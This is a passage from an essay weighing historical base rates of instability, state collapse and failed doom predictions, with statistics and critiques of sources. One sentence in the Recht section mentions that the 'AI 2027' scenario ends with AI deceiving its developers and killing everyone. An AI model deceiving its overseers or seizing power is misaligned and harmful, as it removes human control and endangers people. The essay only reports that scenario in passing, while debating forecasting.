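| End of a democracy, income under $1,000 a head | 12% | 72% |
| End of a democracy, income over $6,055 a head | No cases | – |

Coups show most clearly why a world average is a poor guide, since Bolivia alone had more than 20 attempts and many countries had none. Przeworski's income figures are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices, and $6,055 was Argentina's income when its democracy fell in 1976. Despite his finding, rich democracies can still suffer slow institutional decay, which lists of coups and wars don't include. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, concluded that Hungary was no longer a democracy, after a decade in which its government had gradually weakened courts and news media.

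The type of government matters as well as income. Goldstone and colleagues found the highest risk in partial democracies with factionalism, where rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. The odds of instability in these states were about 37 times those in full autocracies and about 14 times those in full democracies. Full democracies and full autocracies did not differ reliably, so a state may be stable in this sense while treating its people terribly.

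A modern European state can fail suddenly. In early 1997, investment frauds collapsed in Albania and wiped out many Albanians' savings. Crowds looted weapons from army depots, the government lost control of much of the south, and about 2,000 people died. An Italian-led force arrived in April, and the country held elections in June. Albania fits the statistical pattern because it was poor and had left communism only a few years before, but the crisis shows how quickly a financial shock can cause mass disorder in a weak state.

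### How well do warning systems work?

Goldstone and colleagues tried to predict instability two years ahead. They compared 117 onsets of instability with stable countries from the same region and year, and found that four facts were enough to classify about 80% of cases correctly: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority.

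They then tested the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, using only data from before each forecast. They counted a risk score in the top fifth for that year as a warning.

| | Instability began | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model correctly predicted 18 of 21 cases, while picking a fifth of countries at random would have caught about four. But it gave 13 false alarms for every correct warning, so a country with a warning had only a 7% chance of instability in the year in question, compared with 0.3% for a country without one. Some of the false alarms were for countries that became unstable a year later than forecast.

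Accuracy is a poor measure for events this rare. The model was right in 81% of country-years, but someone who always predicted stability would have been right in 98% and missed every crisis. Results from the matched sample can also be misleading, because a quarter of its cases were crises. Instability followed in 87% of the cases in the top tenth of risk scores in that sample, but in only about 11% in the test on all countries.

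Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later retested the model and found that it had become much less accurate. *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, a summary of their article, attributes only part of the decline to the Arab uprisings. The causes of instability seem to change over time, which is a problem for anyone who uses old patterns to forecast the effects of a new technology.

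Newer systems make more detailed forecasts. ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Forecasting is easiest where a war is already under way, because next month usually resembles this one. In the project's competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting violence in countries that have recently been peaceful the "hard problem", and most rich democracies are in this group.

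Unrest short of war is also hard to predict. Barrett and colleagues found that a major unrest event raises the chance of another in the same country within six months by about three percentage points. But a country's recent unrest predicted future unrest no better than its long-run average did. The IMF economists Sandile Hlatshwayo and Chris Redl (2021) gave a machine-learning model more than 340 indicators, and it forecast the next year's unrest correctly about two-thirds of the time.

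### Why these rates are uncertain

Press attention affects any count that relies on news reports. Thailand had mass protests and a military coup in 2006, but the IMF index lists no major event there that year, because newspapers wrote so much more about later Thai unrest. The fall of communism also produced smaller peaks in the index than less important events did in later decades, when Western newspapers covered more foreign news. An apparent rise in unrest may therefore be partly due to increased reporting.

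Recorded crime can rise simply because a definition changes. The FBI's recorded rate of rape rose by 36% between 2012 and 2013, when the bureau adopted a broader definition. Its figures for 2021 aren't comparable with those for other years, because too few police agencies supplied data during a change of reporting system. The number of wars depends on how many deaths a conflict must cause to count as one. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, but only 11 of them killed at least 1,000 people that year.

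How a forecaster classifies a country's government can change the estimate even more. Polity, the dataset that Goldstone and colleagues used to classify governments, scored the United States just below its threshold for democracy at the end of 2020. If a forecaster reclassified a rich country from full democracy to partial democracy with factionalism, multiplying its odds by 14 would raise its chance of a crisis within ten years from about 2% to 27%. But very few rich countries in the data were in that category, so there is little evidence that the multiplier applies to them.

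Crises also come in waves. Barrett (2022) found that unrest was high in late 2019 and fell sharply early in the pandemic, and the Task Force's episodes peaked in the early 1960s and early 1990s. Crises in 20 countries at once may therefore be closer to one independent piece of evidence than to 20.

Clustering matters even more for the worst cases. Suppose 20 countries each have a 5% chance of serious unrest in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that five or more have unrest at once is only about 0.3%. Now suppose one year in 20 brings a shared shock that raises every country's chance to 50%, and the chance is about 2.6% in other years. The average is still 5%, but the probability of five or more at once rises to about 5%. A country's own base rate doesn't measure this risk. In a year with a shared shock, its neighbours would also have few soldiers or police to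 send.

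## How often have whole societies collapsed, and how fast?

Collapse is bigger and lasts longer than crises like those of France in 1958 and Albania in 1997, which both countries survived. It is so rare that researchers have to go back thousands of years to find enough cases. Their records suggest that states often ended within a few centuries, but most of these endings weren't collapses. Even a quick collapse usually took years.

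### What counts as a collapse

In *Goliath's Curse*, the risk researcher Luke Kemp (2025) distinguishes four kinds of collapse. A state collapses when its government falls apart, as in Somalia in 1991. An economy can also collapse, as in the Great Depression, and a population collapses when a large number of people die. Kemp uses "societal collapse" only when all three happen together, fairly quickly and with lasting effects.

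The number of collapses depends heavily on the definition. The Soviet Union permanently lost its political unity in 1991, which counts as collapse under a broad definition but not under Kemp's strictest one, because its cities, schools and power stations kept running. Tests based only on population can also mislead. Latvia has lost about 30% of its people since 1990, mainly through emigration and low birth rates, yet it is a stable member of the European Union.

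Even undoubted collapses can have little in common. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, emptied, and nobody rebuilt it. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but people kept living there, and the eastern half of the empire lasted roughly another thousand years. Because so much can survive, many historians and archaeologists now prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse".

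### How long states have lasted

States are easier to count than civilisations, because historians can usually agree on roughly when a state began and ended. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021. It defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and take resources from them by force.

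An ending in this list doesn't have to be a collapse. It can be Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup in which one Chinese ruling family replaced another. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or they may not have been states. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), all among the most famous examples of collapse. The list therefore records how long states lasted, and we can't use it to count collapses.

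In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used this kind of data to test whether states become more fragile with age. They analysed 324 states from Kemp's list that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and compared the results with those for 291 societies from Seshat, a large database of world history.

Their method, survival analysis, comes from medicine and engineering. Researchers calculate what share of the states that have reached a certain age end soon afterwards, rather than how long the average state lasts. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new states end within 50 years, and that 18 of the remaining 90 end in the next 50. The risk has doubled, from 10% to 20%. Repeating this for each age gives a curve of the risk, which is called the hazard rate. The curve is flat if age makes no difference, and it rises if states become more fragile as they age.

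Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which is why some states survived far longer than average. An adult human's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives much past 100.

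This finding conflicts with Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. It also conflicts with the idea that societies "age in reverse", meaning that the longer a civilisation has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. If that were true of states, the curve would fall. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on predicting collapse, traces this idea to Benoit Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb.

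The new study is much larger than Arbesman's, and the rise remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession. But Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources, so the agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

A state was in no more danger at 400 years old than at 200, so newspapers and blogs are misleading when they sum up the result as a "shelf life" of about 200 years, which implies that states tend to fail once they reach a certain age. The United States turned 250 in July 2026, and these results give no reason to think that age is especially dangerous.

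Estimates of the average lifespan also vary by source. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in a Dutch university magazine, gives 200 years. *Goliath's Curse* gives 326 years for states in general and 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. Differences in which societies are listed and how they are dated probably explain much of the gap. The Byzantine Empire, for example, could be said to have ended in 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or in 1453, when the Ottomans took it. Kemp's BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) says the researchers dealt with such disputes by using both early and late estimates.

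### The states that left no trace

Young states may look safe only because historians have never heard of most of those that collapsed soon after forming. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough for us to see them.

*A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) suggests several ways short-lived states could be missing from historical data. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may have classed it as a revolt or an interlude, as they could easily do with England's republican Commonwealth, which lasted 11 years. Researchers mostly sampled the Seshat data once a century, so they could miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

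Wand's model assumes that the risk of ending never changes. The number of states that end at age t then falls in proportion to exp(−λₛt), where λₛ is the yearly risk. He multiplies this by the chance that a state of that age got into the record, which starts at zero and rises towards one:

recorded lifespans ∝ exp(−λₛt) × (1 − exp(−λₚt))

Here λₚ sets how quickly a state becomes likely to leave evidence. Suppose that λₚ and the rate at which states end are both 0.5% a year. The average state then lasts 200 years, and 18% of states end within 40 years. But a state that lasted 40 years has only an 18% chance of being recorded, compared with 86% for one that lasted 400. Among recorded states, only about 3% end within 40 years, and the average lifespan is 300 years. Historians relying on the record would think that new states hardly ever fail, although the risk of ending was the same at every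 age.

Wand fitted this model to both databases and compared it with Scheffer's using AIC, a score for how well a model fits the data. Scheffer's model did better by only 1.1 points on Kemp's data, which is too little to choose between them, and by slightly more on Seshat's. Wand doesn't claim to have disproved the original finding, and Scheffer and colleagues had already acknowledged a bias against poorly documented states. But if two models fit almost equally well and only one involves ageing, the lifespans alone can't show that states age. A better test would use only places and periods with good written records, where historians are unlikely to have missed a state that lasted 20 years.

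Some evidence for ageing doesn't depend on short-lived states. Kemp's BBC article describes research on the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, which went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Their populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks just before a collapse. Researchers have found the same pattern among the first farmers of Europe. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it covers only two groups, and neither had a state.

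### What happened in 168 crises

Lists of states record when each state ended, but not how bad the ending was. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) instead collects periods of severe stress and records what happened in each one. Its Crisis Database covers 168 cases, from prehistory to the industrial age, some of which turned out fairly well. The cases include Japan's Meiji Restoration, the French Revolution and the break-up of the Mughal Empire.

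In the preprint *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) found no typical crisis. Consequences such as civil war, epidemics and constitutional reform were uncorrelated, so knowing that a society had an epidemic wouldn't help anyone guess whether it also had a civil war. A society's size, religion and period in history also did little to predict the consequences.

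In the 2024 version of the data, the median crisis lasted 22 years, though some ended within a year and others lasted more than 200. About half involved a civil war, and only about 5% ended in some form of collapse. The figures in the final version may differ a little, but it also has 168 cases, so a large change is unlikely. Five per cent of 168 is only about eight cases, so the true share for crises of this kind could be anywhere from 2% to 9%.

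Yet some of the same researchers seem to give a much darker account. In the policy brief *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) write that the "vast majority" of crises led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or even complete collapse. But a crisis needs only one of these outcomes to be counted, so a civil war alone is enough.

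The lack of correlation helps explain how both accounts can be right. If half of crises brought civil war, 40% brought mass death and 40% brought the failure of a major institution, and these were independent, 82% of crises would bring at least one of the three but only 8% would bring all of them. (Only the civil war figure comes from the data.) Most crises would then be terrible for the people in them, but few would come close to a societal collapse.

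The 5% figure is a share of crises, so it doesn't measure the chance of collapse in an ordinary year. Historians probably overlooked many mild crises, and including them would lower the share. But the researchers started with about 250 cases and dropped those with too little evidence, which may have removed some societies that collapsed so completely that few records survived.

### How fast collapses happened

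Kemp's examples show how much the speed of a collapse depends on what we measure.

| Society | What it lost | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Han China | Control of its capital | About five years |
| Cahokia | Half the city's population | About 50 years |
| Late Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean | Most of a network of kingdoms and trade | Less than a century |
| Western Roman Empire | Rule by a single emperor | Less than a century |

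Kemp writes that a small uprising grew until it ended the Han dynasty within five years. This seems to refer to the Yellow Turban revolt of 184 and the warlord Dong Zhuo's seizure of the capital in 189. But the last Han emperor kept his throne, with little power, until 220, so the collapse took five years if it ended when Dong Zhuo seized the capital, or 36 if it ended when the emperor lost his throne.

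Conquest could be faster. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Smallpox and the Aztecs' local enemies did much of the damage. When a society wasn't conquered, its government usually broke down over years or decades, and changes in population and culture could take centuries.

People in different parts of the same empire could also experience its collapse very differently. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360. By the age of 60, she would have seen the soldiers leave, the coins stop circulating and the towns empty. A landowner in southern France at the same time might have noticed little change except in who collected taxes.

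Kemp adds that we may be living through a slow collapse now without noticing. That is possible, but nobody can test it without first saying what should get worse, by how much and by when.

### Kemp's case against the state

*Goliath's Curse* is also an argument about why societies collapse and who suffers. Kemp calls large, unequal societies "Goliaths" rather than "civilisations". In his view, a few people in these societies dominate everyone else by controlling things such as grain, weapons and land that others can't easily leave. Inequality then grows, the elite fight over wealth and office, and corruption spreads. Eventually the society is too weak to survive a drought, invasion or rebellion that it could once have withstood.

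He also argues that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. Most written accounts come from the rich, who had the most to lose. A set of poems written after Egypt's Old Kingdom fell contains complaints about famine and war, but more of the complaints are about poor people now owning beds and tombs. Archaeologists have found that the tombs of ordinary Egyptians did become richer. In Somalia, deaths in childbirth fell by 30% and infant mortality by 24% in the decade after the government collapsed, and most measures improved relative to neighbouring countries.

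This usefully corrects the idea that life without a state must be chaos, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The improvements in Somalia were real, but comparing the country before 1991 with the country a decade later leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed around 200,000 people. The comparison also starts when the government was already fighting a civil war.

Kemp also uses height as a measure. Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, reports that by the end of the Western Roman Empire people were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and that Mediterranean people grew taller again after the empire declined. But the historian Willem Jongman and two colleagues argued in 2019 that Romans were short mainly because of disease, which spread more easily in crowded cities and along trade routes. They found that diet had improved while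 height fell. If they are right, taller skeletons after the fall of Rome are poor evidence that people were better off overall.

Kemp's claim about inequality needs a comparison group. Wismayer writes that signs of rising inequality, such as bigger monuments and richer graves, came before almost every collapse. They also appeared in states that then lasted for centuries. A sign that is present most of the time will come before nearly every disaster but also give many false alarms, as the Task Force's model did.

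The 2026 policy brief also blames inequality, and tries to make such a comparison by studying societies that avoided the worst outcomes. Its examples include Britain in the Chartist period and the United States in the early 20th century, where some of the elite accepted reforms. The Mamluk rulers of 14th-century Egypt, by contrast, spent heavily on monuments during floods and plague. Hoyer and colleagues say civil war followed and the empire collapsed soon afterwards, but the Mamluk sultanate lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived. The brief's lessons about reform rest on only four successful cases, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as rules.

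Kemp doesn't think a collapse today would be a blessing. People now depend on global trade for food and medicine, few know how to farm, and governments have nuclear weapons. Wismayer reports that Kemp considers a self-inflicted global collapse the most likely outcome for the modern world. The lifespans of ancient states can't support that forecast by themselves, so it depends mostly on his inside view of modern dangers.

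### From lifespans to a yearly rate

If the risk is constant, the yearly hazard rate is one divided by the average lifespan. An average of 200 years therefore means 0.5% a year, or about a 5% chance of ending within ten years.

| Average lifespan | Yearly rate | Chance of ending in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 155 years (largest empires) | 0.65% | 6% |
| 200 years | 0.50% | 5% |
| 326 years (states in general) | 0.31% | 3% |

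These rates cover endings of every kind, including coups and changes of dynasty. If one ending in ten was a true collapse (an invented share, since nobody has reliably separated collapses from other endings), an average lifespan of 200 years would imply a collapse risk of 0.05% a year, or 0.5% in ten years. The risk would be higher for a state more than two centuries old if Scheffer and colleagues are right about ageing. Survivorship bias would also make these figures too low.

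Even a perfect figure for ancient states would be a poor guide to modern ones. According to Resource, Scheffer's team left out states founded after 1800 because many still exist and because the team thought modern states behave in fundamentally different ways. The second reason matters more, since survival analysis can handle states that still exist. About 90% of people in the Roman Empire lived in the countryside, and a few bad harvests could ruin a government that depended on taxing them. Neighbours often annexed weak states entirely, which has become very rare since 1945. A failing government can now usually get loans, food aid or foreign troops.

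Since 1945, arguably no country has suffered a lasting societal collapse in Kemp's strictest sense, although some have had long civil wars or lost their central governments. With no cases in more than 10,000 country-years, the rate is probably below 0.03% per country per year, if we treat each country-year as independent.

But countries aren't independent, and that may be the strongest reason to keep studying ancient collapses. In a statement published by the University of Exeter, Scheffer said that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones, such as unfairness and scarcity. The kingdoms of the late Bronze Age relied on each other for metals and food, and many fell within the same few decades. Today, about two-thirds of the world's food energy comes from wheat, rice and maize. Trade lets a country survive a failed harvest by buying from others, but it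 offers little protection if harvests fail everywhere at once. Nobody can estimate the risk of a worldwide collapse from the lifespans of separate states, because there has been only one worldwide economy and it hasn't collapsed.

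## How have earlier predictions of breakdown turned out?

The record of past collapses shows how often societies failed, but not whether anyone can predict a failure. To judge that, we need predictions specific enough to check later. Of six well-known ones, the four about famine, crime, computers and elections were largely wrong. The one about civil war was mostly right, and the one about political unrest got the direction of change right but didn't specify its size.

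### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold 3 million copies, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*.

Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than Ehrlich predicted. World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh in 1974 and 1.2 million in Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. According to the foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, large famines killed fewer than 9 million people worldwide between 1970 and 2022. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich predicted more than 20 times as many deaths in one decade as large famines caused in five.

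Ehrlich was also wrong about what would cause famine. He expected population to outgrow the food supply, but the World Peace Foundation blames the Cambodian famine on Khmer Rouge policies. It attributes the famine in Bangladesh to floods, the after-effects of civil war and a cut in American food aid.

According to Population Connection, a campaign group, Ehrlich later argued that he wrote the book to prevent famine and that nobody could have foreseen the Green Revolution. This was the spread of high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery to poorer countries. Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* agrees that it was the main reason the famines didn't happen. But farmers in India and Pakistan were already growing the new wheat when the book came out, so the warning can't have started it. Ehrlich had also written that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs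 embarked upon now", which makes it hard to read the book as a call for such a programme.

### The superpredators

In the mid-1990s John DiIulio, a political scientist at Princeton, warned of "superpredators", teenagers who would rob and kill without remorse. He predicted that American streets would have about 270,000 more of them in 2010 than in 1990. People had reason to worry. The juvenile homicide rate had risen from about 10 per 100,000 in 1985 to about 30 in 1993, according to *Brief of Jeffrey Fagan et al. as Amici Curiae* (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012), a submission to the US Supreme Court.

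The criminologist Franklin Zimring explained where the number came from in the Los Angeles Times' *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons*, published in August 1996:

(36.5 million − 32 million) × 6% = 270,000

The figures in brackets are the number of boys under 18 that officials expected for 2010 and the number in 1996. The 6% came from a study in Philadelphia, where that share of boys had at least five contacts with the police for any reason. Many of those boys had never been violent. If 6% of all boys were superpredators, the United States would already have had 1.9 million of them in 1996, almost twice the number of children referred to juvenile court the year before. The calculation also includes babies and young children, so more of DiIulio's superpredators in 2010 would have been under six than over 13.

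DiIulio has since admitted his mistake, saying in Retro Report's *Combating the Myth of the Superpredator* that he had expected juvenile crime to double but it halved. He also signed the 2012 brief, as did James Alan Fox, a criminologist who had warned of a "bloodbath".

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many machines would read 2000 as 1900. In early 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called this a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. It also warned that the United States had no national plan to keep essential services running. Others made bolder predictions. The economist Ed Yardeni gave a 70% chance of a severe global recession, and the writer Gary North told his readers to expect the power grid to fail and society to break down.

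The computers did make some mistakes. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, sent more than 150 pregnant women incorrect Down's syndrome screening results, and the United States lost some spy satellite data for a few days. But the power stayed on, and there was no global recession in 2000.

It is harder to say what would have happened without repairs. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and the world spent $300 billion to $500 billion in total, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*. The Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000), but Slate notes that the committee didn't look closely at whether the money was well spent. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that a House subcommittee decided federal agencies had spent their share wisely, because private companies had also spent a great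 deal and their boards would not have wasted money. This is weak evidence, since the same alarm could have misled the boards, and many of them also feared lawsuits.

Italy, Russia and many small businesses prepared late for the Y2K bug or spent little on it, yet they had few serious problems. They may have depended less on old computers, or benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. Even so, the comparison suggests that repairs prevented many errors but probably didn't save society from collapse. Collapse would have required many essential systems to fail at once, in ways that engineers could not quickly fix.

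### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made it easier to produce and billions of people were about to vote. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

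Yet far fewer AI fakes spread than expected. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 that went viral during Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

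These counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed or that people shared only in private messages, and they can't measure how many voters changed their minds. But enough fakes to disrupt elections around the world would have been hard to miss. The prediction failed for 2024, though that is much weaker evidence about later elections because the tools have improved a lot since then.

### Yugoslavia

In October 1990 the US intelligence agencies predicted in *Yugoslavia Transformed* (National Foreign Intelligence Board, 1990) that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. Both predictions were correct. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and by the end of April 1992 only Serbia and Montenegro remained in the federation.

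The estimate nearly reached the opposite conclusion. Its first draft argued that Yugoslavs would "muddle through" because the alternative was too terrible for them to allow, according to *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study published by the CIA. Marten van Heuven, the official in charge, visited Belgrade while analysts were working on the estimate. He and his colleagues decided that the Communist Party and the army could no longer hold the country together, and he reassigned the draft to a different author.

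The estimate was less accurate about the violence. It predicted that the first major fighting would be in Kosovo, where war did not begin until 1998, and contained little about Bosnia, where about 100,000 people died between 1992 and 1995. The U.S. State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* quotes its judgement that "a full-scale interrepublic war is unlikely". Treverton and Miles call the estimate remarkably accurate overall, which is fair for the break-up but overstates its accuracy about the wars. It still deserves a lot of credit, because it named a country, an event and two deadlines while the British and French governments were dismissing American concerns.

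### Turchin's decade of instability

In 2010 Peter Turchin, a researcher who looks for mathematical patterns in history, wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring "growing instability" to the United States and western Europe. He and a colleague, Korotayev, graded this forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020).

Turchin's model treats unrest a little like an earthquake. Nobody can predict the event that sets it off, but pressure builds slowly enough to measure. The model multiplies three kinds of pressure:

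political stress = popular hardship × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Popular hardship rises when wages fall behind income per head, and when more of the population is urban or in its twenties. Competition within the elite rises when there are more wealthy and ambitious people for each government post, and when each of them has a smaller share of the income that doesn't go to workers. The weakness of the state is government debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The model multiplies these three pressures together, so if each rises by 25%, political stress nearly doubles.

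Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast against a long-running archive of political events. The yearly numbers of riots and anti-government demonstrations rose about tenfold after 2010 in both the United States and Britain. Unrest had been low or falling for decades before that, so Turchin could not have made this forecast by extending the recent trend.

There are several reasons not to give Turchin full credit. He predicted "growing instability" without setting a threshold, and when unrest is very low, it's more likely to rise than to fall much further. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, and the data end in 2018, before the much larger unrest of 2020. He published details of his American model only in 2013, and other researchers published the British one in 2017, when most of the decade was over.

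Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, where nobody had built a full model. Turchin and Korotayev present this as further support, but a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or better news coverage of protests, could explain it just as well.

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which Turchin co-wrote, also makes the forecast sound more impressive than it was. It says the forecast was that 2020 would bring a host of crises across rich countries, but Turchin and Korotayev had said that it concerned the whole decade and no particular year. The paper acknowledges that the theory does not predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be. Turchin deserves credit for expecting more unrest when many people expected less, but he did not predict state failure or collapse, and neither happened.

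### The argument from failed prophecies

Some critics of AI doom think that failures like Ehrlich's are part of a pattern. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people have expected technology to destroy civilisation ever since the First World War. They feared bombers, then radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI, but civilisation has survived so far.

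Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way each time. Experts first describe something that could in principle destroy civilisation. Some of them then use looser assumptions to tell a vivid story in which it happens within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists pass on the story without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, usually because they are tired of waiting rather than because anyone has refuted the argument.

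He argues that the public appetite for stories about technology destroying civilisation is so large that a frightening idea can win wide support, even from experts, when important steps in the argument are missing. He does not rule out such destruction. He accepts that weapons become more destructive over time and that each prediction needs to be judged on its merits.

That is a good reason to be sceptical, but some of the predictions on his list have not failed. Nuclear winter is predicted to follow a large nuclear war, which has not happened. Landau-Taylor cites better evidence against it, such as smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models predicted. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report based on computer simulations, warned that growth would reach its limits within 100 years if trends continued, a deadline that is still decades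 away.

The fear of bombers was also partly justified. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Civilisation survived, but Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, and close to 40% in the worst-hit regions. Anyone who ignored Baldwin because civilisation had survived the previous war would have been badly unprepared.

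### Recht's charge that the forecasts are company plans

In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) also compares AI forecasters with Ehrlich, and thinks that charts and simulations make their fears look more objective than they are. The forecasters want credit for how much they got right, but Recht says they learned what to predict from engineers, executives and investors who were already trying to build it. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts".

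This is a fair reason to be less impressed when *AI 2027* correctly predicts the rise of coding agents, since several companies were spending billions of dollars to create them. But it's not a reason to think the predictions are wrong, because a technology is more likely to arrive when companies have the money and detailed plans to build it. Technology companies often miss their own deadlines, as they did with the self-driving cars promised by 2020, so their plans are better evidence of what they will attempt than of when they will succeed.

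Recht's criticism also applies much better to the first half of *AI 2027* than to its ending. Companies plan to build very capable AI, but they do not plan for it to deceive them and kill everyone. Recht writes that they want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but quotes nobody who says so.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving the pollution problems of the 1970s, but he notes that governments in most rich countries required the new filters and treatment plants. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of these gases. The layer is now slowly recovering, but it would be odd to count the chemists' warning as a failed prediction.

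But anyone can use this defence, even when the danger was imaginary. Zimring described it in 1996 as "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose". If crime rose, the people who warned of superpredators would be right, and if it fell, they could say their tough policies had worked.

To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the danger began to shrink before anyone acted, and whether places that did nothing fared worse. Juvenile homicide peaked in 1993, two years before DiIulio used the term "superpredator", which counts against his warning. During the 1990s, nearly every state made it easier to try children as adults, but Fagan and colleagues found no sign that harsher sentences caused the fall in crime. They had an interest in that conclusion because they were arguing against life sentences for juveniles, but the timing supports it.

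Yugoslavia is a useful case because, as Treverton and Miles found, the warning had no apparent effect on American policy. Senior officials were busy with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the decline of the Soviet Union, and some felt there was nothing they could do. The American ambassador, however, worried that such a gloomy estimate would discourage efforts to prevent a war and so help to bring one about.

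### Predictions that nobody could survive to confirm

Nobody will ever point to a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to do so. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence we can see depends on our being here to see it.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face five dangerous technologies, one after another. About 951 planets survive all five if each technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone on the planet, but only about 31 survive if the chance is 50%. In either case, people on every surviving planet can truthfully say that all past predictions of extinction were wrong.

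Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some say that survivors can learn nothing from a clean record, because they could not have seen any other. Others reply that a survivor is still much more likely to live in the safer group. The philosopher John Leslie compared this to facing a firing squad. If 50 marksmen fire and you are still alive, you should suspect that they meant to miss, even though you could never have observed your own death.

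This dispute matters only for predictions of extinction, or of disasters that leave nobody to keep records. It does not help defend Ehrlich, DiIulio or Gary North, because billions of people would have lived through the disasters they predicted and could have confirmed them. Survivors could also confirm a prediction that AI will cause riots or bring down governments by 2030.

### How much weight the record can bear

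Lists of failed prophecies usually leave out predictions that came true. In 1887 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, predicted a world war that would bring famine and topple monarchies across Europe. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and the war with China that he expected never happened, but he was closer than most Western experts.

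The lists also leave out wrong predictions of stability. In August 1978 the CIA reported that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "pre-revolutionary" situation, and the Shah fled five months later. Lists of successes are selective too, since people remember Turchin's forecast and the Yugoslavia estimate because they turned out to be right. A fair success rate requires compiling the list of predictions before anyone knows the results, as in a forecasting tournament.

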